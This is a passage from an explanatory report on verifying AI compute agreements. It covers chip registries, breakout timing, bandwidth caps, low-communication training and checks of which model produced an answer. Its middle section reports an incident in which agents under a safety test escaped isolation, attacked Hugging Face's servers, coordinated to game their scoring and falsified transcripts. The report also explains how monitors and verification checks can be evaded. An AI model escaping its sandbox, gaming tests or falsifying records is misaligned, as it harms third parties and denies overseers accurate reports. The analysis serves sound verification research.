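The first three layers can probably be evaded until engineers solve the research problems. The last three could begin with relatively little preparation, but a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and if the operator is an AI agent, there may be hardly any staff to interview. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also deals with thousands of chips running for months. The port agent's 1,000 accelerators would fall below that scale, and so might an attack that needed only a few of them.

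### Hidden sites and the chip census

The methods for known sites work only if the verifier knows where the chips are. An operator could hide a cluster inside a declared data centre, put one in an undeclared building, or scatter chips among many small sites. The gateway can't help with a building the verifier doesn't know about, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave this problem to others.

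Shavit proposes a register of every data-centre AI chip and its owner. The count would start at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide had the equipment to make such chips. Monitors would record each plant's output and follow the chips through cutting and packaging to the first buyer. If any disappeared, whoever last held them would be responsible. Owners would then report every sale and every broken chip, and the verifier would investigate any owner who claimed to have lost a large number.

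Random inspections can test this register as well as the work. An inspector asks to see the chip with a particular serial number, and the owner has to produce it. If the owner has moved 1 per cent of its registered chips to a secret site, 300 random requests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips, which the owner would have to bring back to show the inspector. But inspectors can't request chips that were never registered.

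Many chips would start outside the verification system. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features and some that governments might be unable to locate. He says these chips set a minimum size for the training runs his system can reliably detect, but he expects them to matter less as newer chips overtake them. Consumer graphics cards would raise the minimum further if operators learned to train large models on them efficiently.

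Even a small gap in the register could be serious. If it missed 1 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents, 150,000 would be unaccounted for. Gathered in one place, they could complete the first section's nine-day run in a little over a day. A site that large would need a lot of power and cooling, which intelligence agencies could look for, but smaller sites would be harder to find. Satellite images might also help, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers them less robust and counts them only as a supplement to its six layers.

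If a chip is missing from the count, all the work it does is undeclared. Monitoring use therefore can't replace counting stockpiles, and the grid agent needs a new count whenever the port agent might have acquired more chips.

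## Moving compute from permitted to forbidden use

Even a perfect record of a cluster's work covers only the past. The port agent's 1,000 accelerators could have spent the last year scanning only the port's own code and still be switched to a forbidden use tonight.

An operator can move compute from permitted to forbidden use in two ways. In covert reallocation, the operator secretly moves declared chips to forbidden work, which monitoring may detect. In a breakout, the operator openly abandons the permitted use and turns its whole stock of chips to forbidden work. Monitoring can reveal a breakout but not prevent it, because the operator no longer cares about being detected.

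In both cases the earlier premise about warning can be written as

D + R < T,

where D is the time the verifier takes to detect the forbidden work, R is the time the rival then needs to respond, and T is the time the forbidden work takes. This is the timeliness condition. In a breakout D is almost zero, but T is much shorter too, because every chip joins the forbidden work.

### A worked example

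Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, on the first section's accelerators, which each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A stock of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finishes the run in about 145 days. A million chips finish it in 14.5 days. An operator that has a million chips but secretly diverts only 5 per cent of them needs 289 days. (Five per cent is a plausible amount to try to hide, since the tightest energy bound in the previous section still left room for 5.9 per cent.)

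If the rival needs 60 days to respond, the verifier has until day 229 to detect the covert run, and the power-based tests detected most simulated disguised runs within a day. The breakout, however, would finish more than six weeks before the rival could respond, even if the rival learned of it in the first minute.

An operator can also combine covert work with a breakout. After 100 days of secret work on 5 per cent of its chips, it has done 35 per cent of the run. If the verifier catches it then, the operator can switch all million chips to the run and finish the rest in nine and a half days. A verifier should therefore treat the discovery of a covert run as the possible start of a breakout.

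All these times are minimums because they assume that a million chips can work on one run as efficiently as 100,000, and that the operator has its code and data ready.

### Better algorithms and ready-made models

Warning times also shrink every year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, a spread so wide that it makes planning difficult. At the low end, a rival loses two-thirds of its warning time each year, and at the high end it loses nearly all of it.

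An operator that already has a capable model can skip most of the training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it for chat on another 14.8 billion, or 1.3 per cent as many. Fine-tuning a model to attack could take more compute than fine-tuning it to chat, but it would probably still take far less than training a new model.

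*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a proposed treaty that would forbid fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how quickly an operator could reach that limit.

| Chips on the forbidden work | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today | Same capability in a year, 3-fold progress | Same capability in a year, 60-fold progress | Fine-tuning with 10²³ FLOP |
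|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5% of a million, covertly) | 289 days | 96 days | 4.8 days | 83 minutes |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 2.4 days | 42 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 days | 4.8 days | 5.8 hours | 4 minutes |

Nobody could in practice spread such a small job over a million chips, so the four minutes is a theoretical minimum. But even 83 minutes is too short for most responses. Deleting the starting model would help if the verifier could confirm it, but Barnett points out that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy, even if it has. The port agent might not need to train at all, since its existing scanner can read the grid's software.

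An agreement can make slow cheating more attractive. In Rahman's model, a very long training run is pointless because a later run with better chips, better algorithms and more money would overtake it. At recent growth rates, the longest worthwhile run lasts about four and a half months, so nobody would choose to train for 289 days. If an agreement slowed progress as much as Rahman assumes, that limit would rise to about two years, and a 289-day run would make sense.

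### Why the size of the stock matters again

The breakout time for a run of C FLOP on N chips, each sustaining r FLOP per second, is

T = C / (N × r).

This formula doesn't depend on what the chips are doing now. If an operator doubles its stock, it halves its rivals' warning time, even if its reasons are innocent and its rivals know exactly how it uses the chips today. The port agent may hold ten times as many accelerators as it needs because it expects more traffic next year, but the grid agent still has to plan for all of them.

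The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the same reasoning. Inspectors checked what the centrifuges were doing, but the agreement also limited the number of centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how growth in compute affects a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Both sides keep acquiring compute while they comply, so catching up takes only 8.61 months if the cheating starts after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two. A monitoring system that takes ten months to expose cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. The paper's suggested remedies are a response deadline that tightens over time,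 an earlier end to the pause, or extra safeguards.

Treaties usually require a state to give notice before it leaves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) bases the length of this notice on how quickly an outside state that had fallen well behind could acquire enough chips to train at the agreed limit. That is a sensible measure for a state that still has to build its data centres. But a member that already has a million chips has nothing to build, so the notice period protects its rivals only if that member chooses to wait until it ends.

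### Limiting the connections between chips

The most developed way to lengthen T is to limit the bandwidth between small groups of chips, called pods. An agreement could let chips communicate at full speed within a pod but allow very little data in or out. Because only training needs constant exchanges of gradients, such a cluster could serve models normally but would train large ones very slowly.

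In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculated how low the data rate between pods would have to be. They used pods of 128 H100s and figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

1. **Find what training needs.** At two bytes per parameter, each pod has to send about 810 gigabytes of gradients per step and receive as much back. The chips finish the arithmetic for a step in 6.2 seconds, so training at full speed takes about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
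2. **Find what inference needs.** A pod can read about 40,000 tokens of prompts a second. Each token takes 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 128,000, which comes to 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much.
3. **Allow for better training methods.** Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator could compress each exchange 100-fold and make exchanges 100 times less often. It would then need only 13.1 megabytes a second.
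4. **Set the limit between the two.** They suggest 1 megabit, or 125 kilobytes, a second. This is enough for inference but about 100 times too little for the improved training.

If the limit slowed training 100-fold, a million chips would need about four years for a training run that would otherwise take 14.5 days. An operator could try to divide the model's layers among the pods and pass each token's intermediate results from one pod to the next, which involves less data than exchanging gradients. In one example, Scher and Thiergart find that the limit would hold training done this way to 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

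The verifier can check the limit with cameras and occasional inspections of the networking equipment, without seeing the model, the data or the code. The operator can also fit the equipment to chips it already has. But loading the Llama model through such a narrow link would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that allows full speed at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. The verifier would have to guard these periods too, since pods could use them to exchange gradients.

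### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of the system in July 2026 and described it in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). They connected two machines, each with two A100s, and measured the traffic between them. Their report appeared on the technical governance site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Rahman also work.

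Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Image generation came closest to it, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes, and video needed less because each clip takes so long to compute. The image peaks were well above the 125 kilobytes that Scher and Thiergart suggested, so a limit designed for text could severely disrupt an image service.

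Another test used DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine takes many steps alone before the machines combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still produced spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor flagged. Spreading the traffic evenly wouldn't have been enough to hide it. Ordinary training, at 2 gigabytes a second, would take about 83 minutes to send 10 terabytes, and sending 100 gigabytes over the same period still requires 20 megabytes a second.

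This version relied on software running on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified the readings. A separate limiter would be harder to fool. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a prototype by Amodo that uses network processors to restrict each tray of chips.

Several of their open questions are about kinds of training that need little communication in the first place:

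- **Reinforcement learning.** Much of this kind of training consists of inference, as the section on telemetry mentioned. *INTELLECT-2*, a 2025 run that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes, used four times as much compute for generating answers as for updating the model.
- **Small add-ons.** In a method called LoRA, the operator trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed, so the gradients are much smaller.
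- **Training inside one pod.** The limit has no effect on work that never leaves the pod. A pod of 128 of the first section's accelerators would need about 310 years for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, but only 23 days for 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also don't know whether commercial inference would stay under the limit, since large services often spread one model over dozens of chips in several machines. They call the approach promising but say their prototype isn't ready for use.

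Even a perfect limiter slows covert reallocation much more than breakout. An operator that hides its cheating has to keep the slow links and accept the 100-fold slowdown, but one that cheats openly can reconnect the fast links. If reconnecting them takes 30 days, the breakout time on a million chips rises from 14.5 days to 44.5, whereas the full slowdown would raise it to about four years. Scher and Thiergart see this flexibility as partly an advantage, because operators could easily resume large training runs if these became safe or if their government left the treaty. But they accept that a restriction meant to last decades would have to be more permanent. Manufacturers could build chips in fixed sets that are difficult to connect to one another, or an agreement could require operators to remove the fast switches from the site instead of turning them off.

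### Training with little communication

Research on low-communication training could weaken limits on communication between machines, even if no one changes the wiring. DiLoCo reduces how often machines communicate, and other methods reduce how much data they send by rounding numbers coarsely or leaving out the smallest changes.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin et al., March 2026) describes what was then the largest such run over the internet. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model trained on nearly twice as many tokens, though the two differed in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

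The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute in the worked example. In December 2025 Epoch AI likewise estimated that the largest completed internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. It found that internet runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, but doubted that they would catch up this decade because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. An operator with a million declared chips would not have that problem, and would need only a way to train across the slow links.

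The main drawback of training copies of a model mostly alone in separate pods would be wasted compute. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so the operator needs 1.5 times as much. Extending the trend to 10,000 copies gives a factor of about six. A million chips in pods of 128 would make about 7,800 copies. By the same calculation, the run would need 5.7 times as much compute and take about 83 days instead of 14.5. This is a long extrapolation from small experiments. Rahman's simulator puts the loss from this cause at between 10 and 85 per cent, but it relies on tests with no more than 16 copies.

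*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, suggests that the loss can be smaller. In its method, groups of chips send updates to a central program that doesn't wait for slow groups. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched conventionally trained ones on standard tests, and training them used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google wants to keep training runs going when chips fail, so companies have a commercial reason to improve these methods whatever happens to arms control.

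The 83-day figure assumes that the links can carry the traffic, and a strict enough bandwidth limit would prevent that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Ramiah and colleagues' warning that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable" now that large-scale training can manage with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. But Scher and Thiergart's limit already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction in the bandwidth training needs. The table applies several reductions to their Llama example, including the largest claimed in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025).

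| Training method | Reduction in bandwidth | Bandwidth each pod would need | Multiple of the 1-megabit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | None | 131 GB a second | 1,000,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | About 100-fold | 1.3 GB a second | 10,000 |
| Decoupled momentum | Up to 3,000-fold | 44 MB a second | 350 |
| Scher and Thiergart's allowance | 10,000-fold | 13 MB a second | 105 |

These reductions come from different and mostly much smaller models, so the table is only a rough guide. *Covenant-72B* provides another check. Its participants could send about 110 megabits a second and receive about 500. At 1 megabit a second, the 70-second exchange would have taken between two and ten hours, depending on whether sending or receiving was the bottleneck, and would have slowed the run 7- to 28-fold. A pod of 128 H100s would slow down more, because it would finish its calculations sooner and spend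 more of its time waiting.

The limit therefore looks adequate against the methods published so far, but another 100-fold improvement would remove its margin. The verifier has little room to tighten it, because 1 megabit is already close to what inference needs. Rahman's simulations suggest that training spread over many small clusters could exceed every current legal threshold, though at a steeply rising cost. He recommends registering chips and limiting the memory in unregistered clusters.

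### Expiring licences, distance and caps

Making chips stop working when their licences expire is the only one of these measures that still has an effect after a breakout has begun. The guarantee processor described in the section on attestation could require such a licence, which an agreed group of governments would renew. If an operator broke out, the other governments would refuse to renew its licences, and each of its chips would shut down when its licence expired.

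The licences would have to be short. The run in the worked example takes about 14.5 million chip-days. If a million chips all received 30-day licences on the same day, an operator that switched them to forbidden use the next day would have 29 million chip-days, twice what it needed. If renewal dates were spread evenly over the month, the average chip would have 15 days left, and the total of 15 million chip-days would still be just enough. Staggered 14-day licences would leave 7 million, about half of what the run needs. Licences could instead limit the number of operations, so they would run out sooner if the operator worked the chips harder.

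Breakout also demands more of the hardware than covert cheating does. Tamper-evident chips can deter an operator that wants to avoid discovery, but one that has already expelled the inspectors doesn't care about leaving traces. The chip has to withstand skilled engineers working on it openly, or destroy itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated approval by several parties as speculative even before considering how governments would react. A state that accepted it would be giving foreigners the power to switch off AI that its hospitals and banks depended on.

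Physical separation is a weak barrier if the operator can connect the buildings with optical fibre, even though chips in distant buildings don't share a fast local network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer might spread a single 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Separation also makes inspection harder, and Barnett recommends the opposite, gathering chips into a small number of monitored data centres. He lists switching chips off under inspection as a last resort. Switching them off would give up all the economic benefits of inference, and the operator could switch them on again unless someone also took them away.

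A cap on the permitted fleet works directly on N. For the rival to have at least W days after a breakout, the operator can hold no more than

N = C / (r × W)

chips, with W converted to seconds. For the worked example and a 60-day response, the cap is about 241,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest single data centres already held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The cap would also have to fall as algorithms improved, to about 80,000 chips after one year of 3-fold progress and 27,000 after two. At 60-fold progress it would be 4,000 after the first year. Operators would be giving up chips while demand for their services was probably still growing.

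The rival can ease this by responding faster. If the grid agent could disconnect its critical systems and install prepared defences in 30 days instead of 60, the same warning would be enough against a fleet twice as large.

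## Whether training is offensive and inference defensive

Bandwidth limits and fleet caps slow large training runs but barely affect inference, so they protect the grid agent only if training is the dangerous activity and inference is fairly harmless. They therefore depend on the third premise, fit, which requires the categories a monitor can tell apart to match the threat. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provide a real example of every combination.

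| | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A training run rewarded a model for probing the computer systems around it | OpenAI accelerated its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended |
| **Inference** | Agents running that model broke into another company's servers | Monitors read agents' written reasoning and flag misconduct |

The examples all come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and relate to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI set out to train an attacker, so the top-left entry counts as offensive only because of its effect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. During one run, the model cheated more and more often by searching for hidden files and testing the limits of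 its tools, and was rewarded for it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the finished model more likely to do the same later.

A perfect detector of training would have flagged both entries in the top row and neither in the bottom row, so it would have delayed the alignment training and allowed the attack.

### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software and what safeguards they would need before release. To find this out, it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public services have. It intended the agents to work alone, without access to the internet.

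Instead, the agents found one another, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the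 tasks the agents discussed. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Monitors on OpenAI's chips would have correctly recorded inference. If OpenAI had declared the test in advance, a signature check would probably have matched the agents' activity to the declared test. Even a truthful statement of purpose would have given Hugging Face no warning, because OpenAI's purpose was defensive.

OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, even though it owned the machines and could read everything on them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and informed law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, a week after most of the activity had died down, and it made the connection the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*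 (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

In this incident, the same computation was also used first for attack and then for defence. In June, agents found a flaw in a program that OpenAI used to store software packages, and exploited it to gain administrator powers. OpenAI later reported the flaw to the program's maker, JFrog, which could then fix it. The search for the flaw ended before anyone decided to patch it, so measuring the search could not have revealed how its result would be used.

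### Training runs that consist mostly of inference

Even a verifier that cares only about training now has trouble telling where it begins, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference to generate the model's attempts, called rollouts.

Published figures for the size of this share vary with the length of the answers and with the unit of measurement:

- *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* timed the first 60 steps of a run on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The September 2026 survey found that generation took 49 per cent of the time, or 58 per cent when the answers included longer reasoning.
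- *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at up to 70 per cent of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.
- *NgramRL* (2026) reports that it can exceed 70 per cent of the time for a step.
- Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, counted operations instead of time. Their run, which the previous section mentioned, spent about four-fifths of its FLOP on generation.

The last figure is surprisingly high. By the first section's rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating it. If the run had trained once on every token it generated, generation would have taken only a quarter of the total FLOP. A four-to-one ratio of generation to training implies that the run generated roughly 12 tokens for each one it trained on. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that only a small part of the output is useful for learning, and they expect inference's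 share to grow as tasks get harder.

The two kinds of work can also take place far apart. In INTELLECT-2, volunteers around the world generated the answers, some on consumer graphics cards, while a central cluster updated the weights. *ReFlow* (2026) describes the same separation in newer systems, which generate and train in parallel on different machines. An inspector at a site that only generates would see only inference, though the site could be doing most of the arithmetic in a training run. *CTRL* (2026) instead runs both kinds of work on the same GPUs, so even a single chip may not fit into just one category.

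A rule could still apply to the weight updates, which remain necessary and still look like training. But they may need only a fifth of the run's compute, so an operator would have to hide much less compute than the whole run uses.

### Capability from longer reasoning

Inference can also make a finished model more capable without changing its weights by giving it longer to reason about each problem. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were responsible for most of the July attack, and that agents tried riskier strategies as their reasoning effort rose.

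In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) distinguishes between using extra inference to run finished models for longer and using it to generate material inside a training programme. He predicts that if the first use grows quickly, it will "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". The European Union's AI Act has such a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who runs a smaller model for long enough might get similar results without crossing the threshold.

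Ord also expects rapid growth in this kind of inference to make it less important to keep models' weights secret, because a stolen model that needs enormous compute for each task is of little use without the chips to run it. The size of a rival's chip stock would then be more informative about its immediate capability, and its history of training runs less informative. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he had softened the prediction about secrecy to only "somewhat" less important.

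Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a similar diagnosis but keep the thresholds. They accept that the link between a model's initial training compute and its capabilities has weakened, citing longer reasoning, self-play and training data written by other models. They still consider training compute the best measure that outsiders can check before a model's release. They would use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and would count all computation that contributes directly to a released model's weights.

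Their counting rule sensibly treats reinforcement learning rollouts as training when they feed an update. It does less about a finished model that reasons for longer, since that reasoning changes no weights. The rule also creates a new problem for the verifier, because a power reading taken while a chip generates an answer can't show whether the operator will later train a model on it, which would count as training, or send it to a customer, which would count as inference.

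AI agents that do research further weaken the boundary between training and inference. METR's investigators delegated much of their analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, although they often found the agents unreliable. In the attack itself, one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to other agents that were looking for ways to fool the test's scoring. None of this was research into better training methods, but if agents can do that research too, permitted inference could reduce the compute that a later forbidden training run needs, and a monitor would record only inference.

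### The case for capping training alone

The best defence of the distinction is that training sets the limit on what later inference can do, whether or not training is itself offensive. A cap on new training would then limit how dangerous future models become, even if operators use today's models to attack. It would also help defenders catch up. If no stronger model were coming, the grid agent could run the best existing one on its own software and repair the flaws it found, without a new model exposing more a few months later.

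The July attack gives this argument some support. The model that did most of the damage had begun reinforcement learning only in May or June. A cap in April that ruled out such runs would have removed the main attacker, though perhaps not GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI responded in part by locking away the model's weights and delaying its own most advanced reinforcement learning runs. By July, a cap on training would have come too late because the weights already existed.

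How much the cap achieves depends on how well longer reasoning can substitute for more training. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs 100 times as much reasoning to match one trained with ten times the compute. A task that takes the better-trained model a million tokens would then take the other model 100 million. At the first section's idealised rate of 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator, the port agent's 1,000 accelerators could still attempt about 1,700 such tasks a day. A company couldn't provide that much extra reasoning to millions of customers, but an attacker could easily use it on one target. The cap would therefore hold back ordinary services more than the attacks that worry the grid agent.

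A cap can also hinder defence. Alignment training changes weights, so a strict cap would restrict it. A size limit that exempted small runs would allow alignment training, but it would also allow the small fine-tuning runs that could turn a code scanner into an attack tool.

Even so, a cap on large runs addresses the threat of a much stronger model arriving, and it doesn't require the verifier to judge anyone's purpose. It gives the grid agent a reason to worry less about future models, but to worry less about an immediate attack, the grid agent would need to know which models the port agent is running and for what purpose.

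### Checking which model wrote an answer

An agreement could allow inference only with models on an approved list, which would identify each model by a hash of its weights. INTELLECT-2 used such hashes on a small scale. Each volunteer's machine hashed the model it had downloaded, compared the result with a published value, and discarded the file if they differed. A matching hash shows that a machine holds the right file, but the machine could still use another model to generate its answers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes the same problem in commercial services, where the model's name is only the provider's claim.

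The verifier can instead re-run a sample of the declared prompts and answers. Rounding differs between machines, as it does when training is re-run, so the check needs a tolerance. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this kind that uses values from the model's last layer. For each token, that layer produces a list of values (4,096 in the smallest model tested). Every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest, which rounding affects least, and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the approved model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer token by token, and compares the resulting values with the operator's record.

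A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a set of digits. An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt caused at least 67, and using a different model at least 125. The test classified every run correctly, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at these error figures, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that the test would work on unfamiliar hardware.

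In INTELLECT-2, recording the values slowed generation by only about 1 per cent, and checking a sample usually took less than a minute. But the method is poor at detecting slight fine-tuning, so the port agent might be able to adjust its approved scanner without being caught. It also can't show that the approved model wrote the text, because an operator can write an answer with another model and then run it through the approved one to produce the right values. To detect this, INTELLECT-2 separately checked how likely the approved model would have been to choose each token.

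### The statistical test in DiFR

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the choice of each token directly. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that fixes the random sequence. A verifier who knows the seed can add identical noise, so the approved model should pick the same token unless rounding has changed a close result. In the paper's experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched.

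For each token the verifier calculates

δ = (s_v + T g_v) − (s_r + T g_r),

where s is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. The subscript v marks the token that the verifier's copy picks, and r marks the one the operator reported. If they are the same token, δ is zero.

Suppose the verifier's copy gives "red" a total of 5.2 and "blue" 5.3, so it picks "blue". If the operator reported "red", δ is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If the operator reported "green", whose total is 2.3, δ is 3.0, and rounding is an unlikely explanation.

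The test then works as follows:

1. **State the hypotheses.** The null hypothesis is that the operator ran the declared model with the declared settings and any differences are rounding. The alternative is that it changed something.
2. **Average over many tokens.** The verifier limits the effect of extreme values and calculates the average, S. One token is rarely enough evidence.
3. **Compare with honest runs.** The verifier raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold τ, which it sets using runs of the declared model on trusted hardware.

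Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, they replaced the declared 16-bit weights with a cruder 4-bit version, which costs less to run. With 300 tokens, S separated the two versions with a score above 0.999, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent or less. A subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results less precisely, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version of the method, which compares values inside the model as TOPLOC does, needed two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights.

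The test was weaker when honest operators could use different hardware, because τ had to allow for more variation. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the test could no longer reliably detect a small change in temperature. One widely used software package differed from the others about as much as a real change of settings did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main results.

That exclusion matters for false alarms. A verifier that tests 10,000 batches a day at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will wrongly flag about 100 of them. Retesting them may not clear them, because the errors can be correlated, as with the telemetry classifiers.

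*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits a small fraction of requests with cryptographic checks and slows the service by less than 1 per cent. It is designed to catch providers that cheat to save money, which have to cheat often to save much. An attacker may need only a few answers. If one answer in a million comes from a forbidden model, a verifier has to check about 3 million answers at random for a 95 per cent chance of including one. The operator may also leave the forbidden model's answers out of its records altogether.

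Customers can also test a service without its provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a method that compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. With about ten answers per prompt, the method detected a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time. But *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found such tests unreliable when the provider substitutes another model only some of the time.

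A full zero-knowledge proof would avoid the tolerance but is still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a more practical proof, which would show that the provider has a valid record of the computation but not which GPUs ran it. Creating that record afterwards would cost at least as much as honest inference, so a provider could not save money by cheating, though an operator with spare chips might accept the cost.

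### Why the model does not reveal the purpose

All these tests compare an answer with what the declared model would produce from the declared prompt, so they don't measure the operator's intention. As with attestation, the port agent could run the approved scanner on software that the grid also uses and pass every test, whatever it meant to do with the flaws, so a pass doesn't reduce the grid agent's suspicion.

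An approved list would help more if it excluded every model capable of a serious attack. But someone has to test models for that ability before approving them, and the July attack happened during this kind of test. The list would also need constant revision, because a model in reinforcement learning changes at every update. Adding each new hash automatically would approve models that nobody had tested.

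Records of how the operator used its models come closer to showing purpose. The cheapest to collect are cloud companies' bills, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates as deployable now. They record which chips a customer used and for how many hours. Cloud companies could also be required to ask customers who owns them and what they want the compute for. The paper rates these identity checks as near-term, and warns that a customer turned away by one company can divide its work among several others. The company also has only the customer's word for the purpose, and an operator with its own data centre has no cloud company to question it.

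An auditor who reads the prompts and answers can learn much more. METR's team read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions, and worked out what the agents did and, to a large extent, why. This took six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on experiments. At that price, an audit of 20,000 transcripts would cost about $6 million. METR published its findings more than six weeks after the attack, which is soon enough to help assign responsibility but far too late to warn anyone of the attack.

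The records can also be false. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. A test like DiFR might well have passed those transcripts, because the model had written the text in them. An auditor would need separate records of what the computers did to catch this.

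A useful audit would require the port agent to let the grid agent's inspectors read the code it scanned, the flaws it found and the instructions it gave its models.

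## What monitoring reveals and who would accept it

The port agent has a legitimate reason to refuse such an audit, because the records that would most reassure the grid agent would also be the most useful to it if it ever decided to attack. For example, the port agent's list of flaws, including those it hasn't patched yet, would show the grid agent how to attack the port.

States face the same problem, which Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to monitor it. An agreement with inspections has to meet two requirements:

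- **Transparency.** As in the earlier inequality, the chance of detecting a violation, τ, must be high enough that cheating doesn't pay. This minimum also rises with how quickly cheating could succeed.
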